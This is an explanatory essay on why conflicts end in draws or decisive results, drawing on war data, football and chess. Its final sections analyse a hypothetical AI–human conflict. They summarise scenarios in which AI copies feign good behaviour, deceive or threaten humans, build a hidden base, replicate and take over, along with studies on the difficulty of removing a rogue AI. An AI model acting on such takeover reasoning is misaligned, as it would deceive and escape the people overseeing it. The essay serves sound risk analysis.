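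A long deadlock may still end in victory. The front in Syria's civil war was deadlocked in late 2023, but in December 2024, after more than 13 years of war, the militant group Hay'et Tahrir al-Sham captured Damascus and the government collapsed.

The institute also reports that the average number of opposing pairs per conflict has nearly doubled since the 1950s. This makes a complete victory harder, as extra tasks do under the sweep rule, because a government has to defeat every group it is fighting.

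Morgan expects drones and other new weapons to make stalemates more likely. Recorded drone strikes rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, but the institute's comparison of endings stops with the 2010s, before most of those strikes. UCDP's *Dataset Download Center* now lists a newer version of the data, 4-2024. In Myanmar, resistance groups have used cheap drones against a much better equipped army, but the army had reportedly made substantial gains by early 2026, so drones haven't secured a stalemate there.

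### How well strength predicts the outcome

Researchers usually measure a state's strength with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages the state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. To compare two states, they divide one state's score by the sum of both. This capability ratio has the same form as Tullock's formula with $r = 1$. If one state's score is four times the other's, its capability ratio is 0.80.

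Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning on the same underlying data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which was an order of magnitude better at predicting which side, if either, prevailed.

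A tenfold improvement can still leave a lot unexplained. If the capability ratio removed 2% of a guesser's errors, a measure ten times as good would remove 20%. But Carroll and Kenkel's result suggests that the data on population, industry and armies contain useful information about outcomes, and that dividing one total by another discards most of it.

One reason may be that the ratio doesn't treat stalemate as a separate outcome. Suppose that of 100 disputes, 80 end in stalemate, the stronger side wins 16 and the weaker side wins 4. A forecaster who always predicts a win for the stronger side is right 16 times, while one who always predicts a stalemate is right 80 times. But the stronger side wins 16 of the 20 disputes that have a winner, so a measure of strength can predict outcomes poorly overall and still be a good guide to who wins when somebody does.

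The capability ratio also leaves out absolute strength. A poor state with ten times the capability of a poor neighbor may still be unable to supply an army across the border.

Which country looks stronger also depends on how power is measured. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes a proposal by Anders, Fariss and Markowitz to use surplus domestic product, the national income left after everyone has the bare minimum to live on. Suppose two countries each have an income of $100 billion, one with 100 million people and the other with 10 million, and subsistence costs $700 per person. The first has $30 billion left for everything else, including war, and the second has $93 billion. The second could therefore spend about three times as much on fighting, despite having the same total income and a tenth of the population.

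Distance can also shrink an advantage. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) criticises researchers for overlooking the loss-of-strength gradient, the tendency of a state's power to weaken farther from home. If a state has ten times its opponent's strength at its own border, and that strength halves with every thousand kilometres, it has only 1.25 times the opponent's strength after three thousand.

Steinback and Childs (2023) argue in *The Deficiency of Disparity* that the ability to project power was central to three cases in which a state or movement that looked outmatched either won or forced a stalemate: the Russo-Japanese War, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine. Russia was much larger than Japan in 1904, but it had to supply its army in Manchuria along a railway thousands of kilometres long. Steinback and Childs picked these cases because the weaker side did well, so the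 cases show how a weaker side can avoid defeat but not how often it does.

The Taliban also benefited from a refuge. They recruited, trained and recovered in Pakistan's tribal areas, so a stronger army could win battles in Afghanistan without reaching them in Pakistan. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that rebels had bases in a foreign country in more than half of all insurgencies since 1945. Comparing the sizes of two armies doesn't account for such bases.

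### The wars that nobody fights

Even a perfect measure of strength would give misleading results if researchers looked only at wars. A side that is almost certain to lose has a good reason to concede before a war starts. If it does, the stronger side gets what it wants without fighting, and its success is missing from the data on wars. Political scientists call this a selection effect.

To see how large it can be, suppose there are 200 disputes, half at a strength ratio of 2 and half at a ratio of 100, and that wars follow the sweep rule with $k = 2$. The weaker side concedes in 20 of the disputes at a ratio of 2 and in 95 of those at a ratio of 100, which leaves 85 wars.

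| | Stronger side gets its way | Draw | Weaker side gets its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all 200 disputes led to war | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| The 85 wars that happen | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| All 200 disputes, with concessions counted | 78% | 18% | 4% |

The stronger side wins less than half of the 85 wars, but it gets its way in almost four-fifths of all the disputes.

Selection is harder to correct when the weaker side knows something that the data don't contain. Suppose one side has ten times the other's army and industry in every dispute. In nine disputes out of ten, the weaker side has no offsetting advantage and concedes. In the tenth, the weaker side has mountains to hide in or a rich foreign sponsor, so the true strength ratio is only 2, and the weaker side fights. The historian sees only wars with a tenfold material advantage, and the stronger side wins 44% of them. If every weaker side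 had fought, the stronger side would have won 79%. Controlling for the size of the armies doesn't help, because the ratio between them is the same in every dispute.

This may be part of the reason why famous wars between unequal opponents so often go badly for the stronger side. The weaker side usually had a chance to give in but chose to fight.

Selection can also make strength look more effective than it is. A state that can choose when to attack will avoid wars it doesn't expect to gain from. Suppose a state holds half of the disputed prize, fighting would lose it 0.2 of the prize's value, and a draw restores the status quo. Under the sweep rule with $k = 2$, the state expects to gain from attacking only if it is more than 2.3 times as strong as its opponent. Wars between equals, which end in a draw most often, would then be missing from the record. Which of these effects is larger depends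 on whether war is more likely between equals or unequals, and *Power, Parity, and Place* points out that researchers disagree about that.

The rise in draws since 1946 could be explained in the same way only if the mix of wars had changed enormously. Fewer lopsided wars would mean more draws even if battles went exactly as before. But if every war had a strength ratio of either 2 or 100, the share with the lower ratio would have to rise from about a tenth to almost all to raise the draw rate from 6% to 44%. Lopsided wars still happen, such as those against Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

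Fortna's test of relative capabilities is relevant here, but it is only as reliable as its measure of strength. If it uses something like the capability ratio, a finding that strength makes little difference may be due more to that measure than to how strength actually affects the way wars end.

Selection also leaves the fewest wars between the most unequal sides. Only 5 of the 85 wars in the earlier example have a strength ratio of 100. If the chance of a draw were at least 0.3 however large the advantage, the stronger side would still win all five about 15% of the time. And if one or two of them ended in a draw, the historian couldn't tell whether there was such a floor or whether the weaker side had fought because it was stronger than it looked.

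## What do games with measurable skill show about draws?

Nobody knows exactly how strong an army is before it fights, and large wars are rare. Both problems are much smaller in football and chess. Footballers have market values, chess players have ratings, and both games produce thousands of results, many of them draws.

### Football and the three rules

*An Application of Contest Success Functions for Draws on European Soccer* tested the Nature, margin and sweep rules on 10,569 matches from seven European leagues. It measured a team's strength by the average market value of its line-up on the website Transfermarkt, and gave the home side a bonus. For each rule, it found the parameters that made the actual results most likely. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

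| Rule | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Sweep | −10,714 |
| Margin | −10,715 |
| Nature | −10,886 |
| Home advantage only, talent ignored | −11,375 |

The sweep and margin rules are practically tied, so we can't tell from these matches which is better. Both beat the Nature rule by far more than chance would explain, although the evidence is weak for Spain and Germany taken alone.

The Nature rule does badly because it makes draws depend on the two teams' total strength. English line-ups were worth more than four times as much as Turkish ones. Estimated on all leagues together, the rule implies that two average English teams draw about 19% of the time and two average Turkish teams about 33%. About a quarter of matches in each league actually ended in a draw. In a separate regression, the two teams' combined market value also had no significant effect on the chance of a draw, while a larger gap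 in value made a draw less likely.

For the sweep rule, the estimate of $k$ is 1.52 for all leagues together, and ranges from 1.43 in Spain to 1.56 in France. The exponent on market value is about 0.5, so a line-up worth four times as much gives a strength ratio of only 2. Without home advantage, these estimates imply:

| Ratio of market values | R | Richer team wins | Draw | Poorer team wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
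| 1 | 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 | 2 | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| 9 | 3 | 65% | 23% | 12% |

Draws become rarer only slowly as the gap in talent widens. A team with nine times its opponent's market value still wins only about two-thirds of the time.

The estimates of $k$ are close to 1.44, the value at which effort peaks under the sweep rule. The study calls this surprising and has no clear explanation. The closeness may not need one, because effort hardly changes near its peak. Effort would be within 2% of its maximum in any sport where between 13% and 38% of even matches end in a draw.

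### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players and chess programs, known as engines, have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher, the system predicts that player's average score per game:

$$p_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}p_d = \frac{R}{R+1}, \qquad R = 10^{D/400}$$

The right-hand side is Tullock's formula, but here it gives an expected score instead of a chance of winning. A player with a lead of 191 points has a strength ratio of 3 and an expected score of 0.75. Very different results fit that score:

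| | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.75 |
| No losses | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Sweep rule (k = 2) | 56% | 38% | 6% | 0.75 |

Someone who reads 0.75 as the chance of winning could be wrong by 25 percentage points. The sweep rule with two tasks gives the Elo score exactly, at any strength ratio, because it turns the same number of each side's wins into draws.

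Real matches can also end with the same score but different numbers of draws. The final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) normally has 100 games. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the finals that the engine Stockfish has won, including two that it won by 58.5 to 41.5. It won 27 games, drew 63 and lost 10 in the 2022 final of season 23, and won 35, drew 47 and lost 18 in the final of season 27.

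A rating gap limits how likely a draw can be, because the favourite scores half a point less for a draw than for a win. The draw probability can't exceed twice the difference between 1 and the favourite's expected score.

| Rating lead | R | Expected score | Most draws possible | Draws under the sweep rule (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 72% | 46% |
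| 200 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 48% | 37% |
| 400 | 10 | 0.91 | 18% | 17% |
| 800 | 100 | 0.99 | 2% | 2% |

These limits are only as accurate as the Elo formula. The statistician Jeff Sonas examined 266,000 games from 1994 to 2001, and his results imply that a player with a 200-point lead averaged about 0.73 points per game, a little less than the formula predicts. That would allow draws in up to 53% of games instead of 48%.

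### Better players draw more often

The Elo formula predicts an even score between two players of equal strength, whether they are beginners or world champions, but the champions draw far more often. The chess grandmaster András Adorján commissioned a count of games between players with similar ratings. Below a rating of 2100, 32% of the games ended in a draw. At 2700 and above, the level of the world's elite, 58% did.

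Draws have also become more common over time in world title chess matches. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that three quarters of the games in the 1886 match for the first world title had a winner, compared with less than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. It attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

Draws are even more common in correspondence chess, because players have days for each move and may consult engines. In the top events between 2010 and 2013, 82% of games were draws. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the figure at around 98% in many tournaments today. Ten players shared the world title in the championship final that ended in 2025.

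None of the three rules predicts that draws become more common when both players improve equally, but in chess they do, because a win usually requires the opponent to make a mistake. When both players improve, each makes fewer mistakes and so gives the other fewer chances to win. Some draws between elite players are deliberate, since a player content with half a point can steer the game towards a dull position. But deliberate draws don't explain why correspondence players find so few wins, even in tied tournaments where they have good reason to look for them.

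Nickel helped to organise a trial of one possible remedy, with 13 players and 78 games, starting in November 2025. The scoring system, devised by Venceslav Rutar, gives 5 points for a win and none for a loss. In a draw, the players split 4 points, 2–2 if they finish with equal material and 3–1 in favour of the player with more material if they don't. The trial uses these scores only to break ties.

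### Why engine matches start from lopsided positions

Chess engines are much stronger than any human, so one would expect many draws when they play each other from a balanced start. In 2017 the engine AlphaZero was clearly better than the version of Stockfish it faced over 100 games, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It won 25 of its 50 games with white, which moves first, and only 3 of its 50 with black.

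A final in which almost every game is drawn is a poor way to find the better engine. Organisers therefore choose the opening moves themselves. As the African Chess Confederation explains in its report on season 23, they pick openings that give one side a comfortable advantage, and each engine takes a turn with that side. The finals that Stockfish won show how much the results have changed:

| TCEC final | Stockfish won | Drawn | Stockfish lost |
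|---|---|---|---|
| Season 16 (2019) | 14 | 81 | 5 |
| Season 20 (2020–21) | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| Season 23 (2022) | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| Season 27 (2024–25) | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| Season 29 (2026) | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Draws probably fell mainly because of the choice of openings. Stockfish lost 23 games in 2026 and only 5 in 2019, yet it won the 2026 final by a larger margin, 59–41 compared with 54.5–45.5 in 2019.

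An opening can be too lopsided to be useful for comparing engines. If the favoured side always wins, each engine wins one game of the pair, and the result doesn't show which is better. In a useful opening, the better engine can win from the favoured side and hold a draw from the other.

These finals show that a draw rate depends on the starting position as well as the players' skill. The same is likely true of a war in which one side begins with most of the territory.

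### Games that nobody can win against perfect play

Some games are solved, meaning we know how they would end if neither player made a mistake. In a finite two-player game where the players take turns and there is no luck or hidden information, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. The first player can force a win in Connect Four, while both players can force a draw in noughts and crosses and in checkers.

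Even the most intelligent player can do no better than draw against a perfect opponent at checkers, so the draw floor against that opponent is 100%. Mathematicians haven't solved chess, but most strong players believe it is also a draw. Databases give the correct result for chess positions with up to seven pieces, and the computer chess championship TCEC stops games that reach them. According to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), 34% of the games in that season's final ended this way.

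The argument requires a perfect opponent, and nobody plays a large game perfectly. Suppose a player starts from a drawn position and has the same small chance on every move of making a mistake that loses the game. The opponent never misses such a mistake. The player's chance of getting through the game with a draw is then:

| Chance of a losing mistake on each move | 4 moves | 40 moves | 200 moves |
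|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 96% | 67% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 96% | 82% |

A drawing strategy doesn't help a player who can't find it, and a longer game gives more chances to go wrong. The second player makes at most four moves in noughts and crosses, while 40 is a fairly ordinary number for a chess game. With a 1% chance of a losing error on each move, a player would nearly always survive noughts and crosses but lose about a third of the time at chess.

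Treating the error rate as fixed also understates what a stronger player can do, because they can choose positions in which the opponent is more likely to make a mistake.

### Engines that start without a piece

In chess matches at material odds, the engine starts without one of its pieces, in a position that it would almost certainly lose against perfect play. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, to play such games against humans.

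Leela didn't always do well when giving odds. Sadler describes how the grandmaster David Navara beat an early version 7–3 in 2024, with six wins, two draws and two losses. Later versions have done much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a slow event held that November and fast games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, report individual matches. "Blitz" here usually means three minutes for each player plus two seconds a move, while the slow games in Jerusalem allowed 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

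| Human players | Engine plays without | Pace | Engine won | Drawn | Humans won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Knight | Slow | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Rook | Blitz | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Top-50 grandmasters | Rook | Mostly blitz | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| All players in Jerusalem | Rook | Slow | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| Titled players in Jerusalem | Rook | Slow | 9 | 5 | 3 |

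(The top-50 figures may include Nakamura's games, and the last row is part of the row above it.)

After giving up a rook, the engine still scored 0.75 per game against the top-50 grandmasters, which is a strength ratio of about 3 in its favour on the Elo scale. Only 19% of the games were drawn, about half of what the sweep rule with two tasks predicts for that score. With 59 games the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that humans who have to move quickly make too many mistakes to draw often.

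The humans in Jerusalem had plenty of time and seldom lost through simple blunders. The engine kept the position complicated until its opponent missed something, then gained ground as the opponent made further small errors. Lichess, which hosted the games, scores each player's accuracy using engine analysis. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. A player with an extra rook can win by playing almost perfectly, but few people can do that for a whole game.

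Some of the draws came from the way the engine chooses its moves. It is set up for opponents strong enough to score 50% despite the handicap, so when the opening goes well for the human, it often repeats the position for an early draw. According to Leela Chess Zero, weaker players take these draws while stronger players play on. A human who wanted only to avoid defeat could probably do so more often than the table suggests.

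A later challenge made this difference clearer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to win more games than they lost, over 30 games in a row, against an engine that gave up its queen for a knight. Participants found draws fairly easy to get, but these didn't help them win the prize. The engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, at three minutes each or similar speeds. The organiser then allowed an extra second per move, and players with international titles played more than 400 games at the new pace. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20–14. The next best player scored 25–32.

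One second per move helped a lot because beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average. Even players who were far ahead often failed to finish the game. The engine would block the position, so they had to give back material to make progress, and many couldn't win an endgame when they were only one piece ahead.

More thinking time helps humans even when they play well at speed. The engine performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz without a rook, but only 2321 in the slow games. According to Leela Chess Zero, this means the humans played about 600 points better in the slow games, a strength ratio of about 32. It estimates that a slow match would be fair against a human rated about 2400 if the engine gives up a rook, and 2600 if it gives up a knight. That difference is 200 points, so going from blitz to slow chess helped the humans about three times as much as having the engine give up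 a rook instead of a knight.

These results come mainly from people who run or support the project, and the players chose to take part. There are few slow games, many of the Jerusalem players were juniors whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength, and the engine ran on a home computer at blitz speed. The estimate of how much material a given skill advantage can offset could easily change. But the finding that enough skill can make up for a rook against very strong humans doesn't depend on any single match.

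### What the board leaves out

Some draws in chess exist only because of its rules. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, even if the opponent wants to continue. War has no such rule to end it when armies repeat the same failed attack. In xiangqi, or Chinese chess, draws are even more common than in chess because some pieces can't cross the river in the middle of the board and so can only defend.

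Both players also see the whole board. Neither can hide a rook, pretend to be weaker than it is, or prepare an attack before the other knows the game has begun. A military commander can do the equivalent of all three. This secrecy can help a stronger side prevent resistance or a weaker side survive.

Material hardly grows during a game of chess. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes a stronger piece, but a player can't use an extra rook to build another. In a war, a side can increase an early lead by capturing factories or oilfields, and a side that is behind may recover during a pause in the fighting.

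A chess player can't change the board. An engine that starts without a rook has to win with its remaining pieces, on the same 64 squares, against an opponent who can't bring in allies halfway through. Outside games, the stronger side may invent a weapon that the other didn't expect, and the weaker side may destroy a bridge.

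## Could either side finish a conflict between AI systems and humans?

Some people who ask whether AI would win a conflict with humans picture AI systems in charge of the world, and others picture every human dead. The difficulty of killing everyone is a good reason to doubt that humans would go extinct, but it may do little to prevent AI systems from taking control.

### Five possible endings

| How the conflict ends | Who can still contest control | Result |
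|---|---|---|
| Humans remove the hostile AI | Humans | Decisive |
| AI takes control and humans survive | AI | Decisive |
| Humans die out | AI, if it survives too | Decisive |
| Hostile AI copies survive without controlling much | Both | Standoff |
| Each side holds part of the world | Both | Standoff |

A result is decisive if the loser can no longer contest control, even if the loser survives. If AI systems confined all humans to one island and could easily put down a revolt, humans would hold part of the world but would still have lost. Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" in this sense in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He counts humans as defeated if they are killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

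Humans could also die out without either side winning. If the AI systems relied on power stations that only people could run, the systems would stop working soon afterwards.

Control and extermination are difficult for different reasons. To exterminate humans, an AI system has to reach every community, including ones that could never threaten it. To stay in control, it can ignore those communities, but it has to withstand every serious attack from then on. An attacker that only wants to wreck civilisation, by contrast, doesn't need to survive the attempt. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction for this reason.

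A draw floor can therefore apply to one aim but not the other. Suppose an AI system is 100 times as strong as humans, the sweep rule applies with two tasks, and there is a 30% chance that some humans live where the AI system cannot reach them, however strong it is. If those survivors are too few to resist, the AI system takes control 98% of the time but exterminates humans only 69% of the time. In 29% of cases, humans survive under AI rule.

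### An advantage that nobody can answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale narrows the definition to make it easier to apply. Under this definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, would plausibly be willing to do so, and can keep improving its own.

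An actor that meets this definition doesn't have to defeat its rivals straight away. Once it has frozen their progress, it can accept a standoff while its lead grows.

The nearest historical case is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Pimpale recounts that senior military officers argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up, and that President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of deaths it would cause. Nobody knows whether such an attack would have given the United States control of the world.

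Bostrom argues that much of what holds humans back in such a position wouldn't restrain an AI system. One example, in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, is people's reluctance to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A side that holds a fifth of the world and cares only about its average holding would gamble it for the whole world at any chance of success above 20%. If it valued a holding at its square root, as in the oilfield example, it would need a chance above 45%. But an AI system might be cautious too, and even if it weren't, its boldness would only make a war more likely to start, not easier to finish.

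Pimpale also sets out the main objections. A new weapon may take experiments, energy and time that intelligence can't replace, and it may fail on first use. The leader's secrets may leak. The victim may also be able to retaliate, which Pimpale says requires it to be willing to strike back, able to do so, and able to hurt the attacker in a way the attacker minds. A decisive advantage has to remove at least one of these conditions.

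Retaliation, the last of the three, may be the weakest against an AI attacker. An AI system with copies in many places might hardly be affected by losing a data centre. But retaliation could still work if it destroyed power supplies or factories that all of the copies needed.

Bostrom's argument is strongest if an AI system goes from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, because nobody else would have time to respond. Pimpale thinks this would take months or years with current methods, which are based on large language models. Several AI projects would then advance together without any gaining a huge lead. A hostile system might face other AI systems still working for humans, and the result could be a standoff between several powers.

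Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among the companies and governments that own AI systems wouldn't help if those systems had goals that conflicted with humans' and cooperated with one another. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AI systems compared with that of humans.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's main argument doesn't depend on AI being much smarter than people. He supposes that around 2036 somebody trains a system that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

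It would also be only 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy counted as one worker and every human worker opposed them, humans would start with an advantage of between 10 to 1 and 20 to 1. The argument therefore depends on the number of copies growing. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine. If their number doubled every year, they would match the human workforce in about three to four and a half years.

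AI systems would have to avoid a fight during those years. In the sweep-rule example where one side doubles its relative strength after every draw, an AI population that began fighting with a tenth of humans' strength would eventually win less than 3% of the time. Humans would nearly always defeat it in the first round or two.

Karnofsky's scenario fits this result. The AI systems mostly behave until they have a real chance of winning, as rebels often do before a revolution. Meanwhile they acquire what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place with servers and factories that humans can't easily shut down. It might officially belong to human allies who were bribed, deceived or threatened. Governments could suspect what was going on and still hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Once the AI systems have built up enough resources there, they attack, which ends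 the standoff.

The most doubtful assumption is that the copies all join the same side. Karnofsky explicitly asks the reader to suppose that AI systems coordinate against humans, and postpones the question of why they would. If most copies stayed loyal, copying would also strengthen humans, who could have hundreds of millions of AI workers looking for the hostile ones.

The copies also need chips, and people run the factories that make them. Better software could fit more copies onto each chip for a time, but repeated doubling would eventually require more hardware. Large hardware orders are easier to notice than software.

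### How hard is it to kill every human?

In 2025, the American research organisation RAND published a study of AI and human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. It then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

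The nuclear war scenario supported the hypothesis. The team thought that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI system launched every warhead in the world, of which there are more than 12,000. Natural pandemics have always left survivors too. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

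But the team also concluded that engineered pandemics were a plausible extinction threat, though communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle. They reached a similar conclusion about deliberately heating the planet with gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. Causing extinction would be "very hard", in Vermeer's words, but possible.

An AI system would need four things to succeed:

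- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its plans
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to pursue the survivors after society collapsed

This is evidence that extermination is hard, but it doesn't establish a minimum probability of a draw. The number of warheads limits only one method, and an AI system could switch to another.

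Survivors would also have to withstand more than one attack. Suppose people remain in 1,000 isolated communities and an attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all of them is only 37%. If it then searches again, with the same chance of destroying each remaining community, the chance that none survive rises to 99.9%. Isolation therefore protects people permanently only if something stops the attacker from coming back.

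The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) makes the more basic objection that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. The Dutch surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, which the Observatory calls a death rate of 0.01%. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people. Once an AI system had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

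The comparison probably makes conquest look too easy. The figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the days before the surrender, and a German army was already in the country. The occupation also ended within five years because other countries kept fighting. An AI system that took over one country would face the same problem. But if it took over every country at once, no outside army would be left to reverse the result.

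The Observatory is right that we can't use the study to estimate how likely a decisive result is. RAND deliberately asked only whether AI could kill everybody, and most of the ways humans could lose control don't require that.

### How hard is it to remove every copy?

Humans might have a similar problem. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do on its own, at short notice, about a hostile AI system that had spread around the world. He considers three desperate measures and expects none to work reliably.

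| Measure | How it might help | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Damage electronics on the ground | Uncertain effect on computers inside buildings, enormous damage to humans' own power supply, risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | Too many alternative routes, severe harm to society, copies survive on the machines they already occupy |
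| Specialised AI tools | Compete with the hostile AI for computers, or find and delete it | Nobody has built them, and humans could lose control of them too |

Vermeer estimates that the first measure would take roughly 150 nuclear explosions to affect a tenth of the world's land strongly enough. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

An internet shutdown could contain the AI system without eradicating it. A shutdown would be hard to carry out because the network has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private connections. Even if it worked, humans would have to organise the search for surviving copies without the internet.

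Vermeer thinks the AI tools look somewhat more promising. A tool restricted enough to be safe might be too weak to beat an unrestricted opponent. But its owners could run it on whole data centres, while the hostile system might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines.

Removal becomes harder if the copies regrow between attempts. Suppose they occupy 100 sites and humans have a 99% chance of clearing each one. Humans then remove every copy 37% of the time. If any survivor can spread to 100 sites again before the next attempt, each new attempt also has a 37% chance, and humans need five attempts to be about 90% sure of success. Each attempt might involve another shutdown of the internet.

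Human survivors would recover far more slowly than AI systems. If 5,000 people were left and their number doubled every 25 years, it would take about 500 years to reach 8 billion. A few surviving copies of an AI system could affect the conflict much sooner than a few surviving people, as long as the copies had computers to run on.

These results depend on how Vermeer framed the problem. He assumes that the AI system is, or soon will be, distributed around the world and can function without human maintainers. He also doesn't cover local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, or efforts to deter or persuade the AI system, although he thinks both would probably be critical parts of a full response. Countries that had planned together would have more options than one country acting alone in a crisis. The study is therefore good evidence that humans shouldn't count on a last-minute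 global remedy, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't remove a hostile AI system earlier.

Failing to remove the AI system wouldn't guarantee a standoff. Vermeer is considering an opponent that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, so if humans can't stop it, they may lose. Similarly, evidence that AI can't easily exterminate humans doesn't show that humans would keep any control. To predict a standoff, we need reasons to think that both sides would fail.

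The best human response depends on whether removing a hostile AI system is hard or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack. Those investments could help prevent a hostile AI system that humans can't remove from ruling them.

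### Who keeps the machines running?

Today's AI systems rely on people to run power stations, replace broken equipment and manufacture chips. An AI system that won a war before it could do these jobs itself might not keep running for long. If a tenth of its remaining hardware failed each year and nobody replaced it, half would have failed in less than seven years and nine tenths in about 22 years.

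AI systems' dependence on human technicians is perhaps the best argument against a quick AI victory, but it protects humans' lives better than their control. A system that needs technicians has a reason to keep them alive, but they wouldn't necessarily be in charge, just as farmers seldom run the governments that depend on them for food.

To use this dependence as leverage, people would have to stop working for the AI system, which might be hard to organise. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit human allies with money, promises, deception or threats, and some of those people might not know who they were working for. A country or company that relied on AI systems for income might also refuse to join a boycott.

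A standoff is more likely if each side depends on the other. Suppose humans need AI systems to operate hospitals and banks, and the AI systems need humans to build chips. Either side could badly damage the other by withdrawing, so both might prefer to leave the dispute unresolved. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems trade with humans would strengthen this restraint.

But mutual dependence can end. Robots may learn to maintain data centres, or humans may build ordinary software to replace the AI systems in their hospitals. Whichever side becomes independent first could then attack with much less harm to itself.

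### Where the two cases disagree

Most of the disagreement comes down to three assumptions:

| | Makes a decisive result more likely | Makes a standoff more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | One side grows faster, and the other can't stop it | Both grow at similar rates |
| Dependence | One side can do without the other | Each needs something that only the other provides |
| Draw floor | Enough strength overcomes every refuge | Some refuge stays out of reach, and its holders can still resist |

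Growth probably matters most, because it can change both how much one side depends on the other and whether a refuge is safe. An AI system that needs human technicians this year may have robots to do their work in ten years, and a stronger attacker may be able to reach a refuge that was once safe. A standoff based on dependence or refuge is therefore likely to last only while neither side is pulling far ahead.

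A true draw floor would persist despite such growth, but neither RAND study establishes one. The extinction study identified plausible ways to reach even a dispersed population. Removing an AI system is very difficult now, but Vermeer suggests that planning and new tools could make it easier. The threat of a ruinous draw comes closer to providing a floor, but it stops working if the stronger side no longer needs what would be destroyed or finds a way to disable the threat.

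Growth could also favour humans. If they detect a hostile AI system while it still runs on a few machines, they can improve their defences and remove it before it spreads. Pimpale points out that frontier AI projects are currently vulnerable to sabotage and physical attack. The outcome may depend heavily on how early the conflict starts and who notices it first.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

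An AI system that can't obtain hardware and keep copies running on it would have trouble surviving a shutdown by its owner. The 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives results for 11 tasks related to self-replication. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

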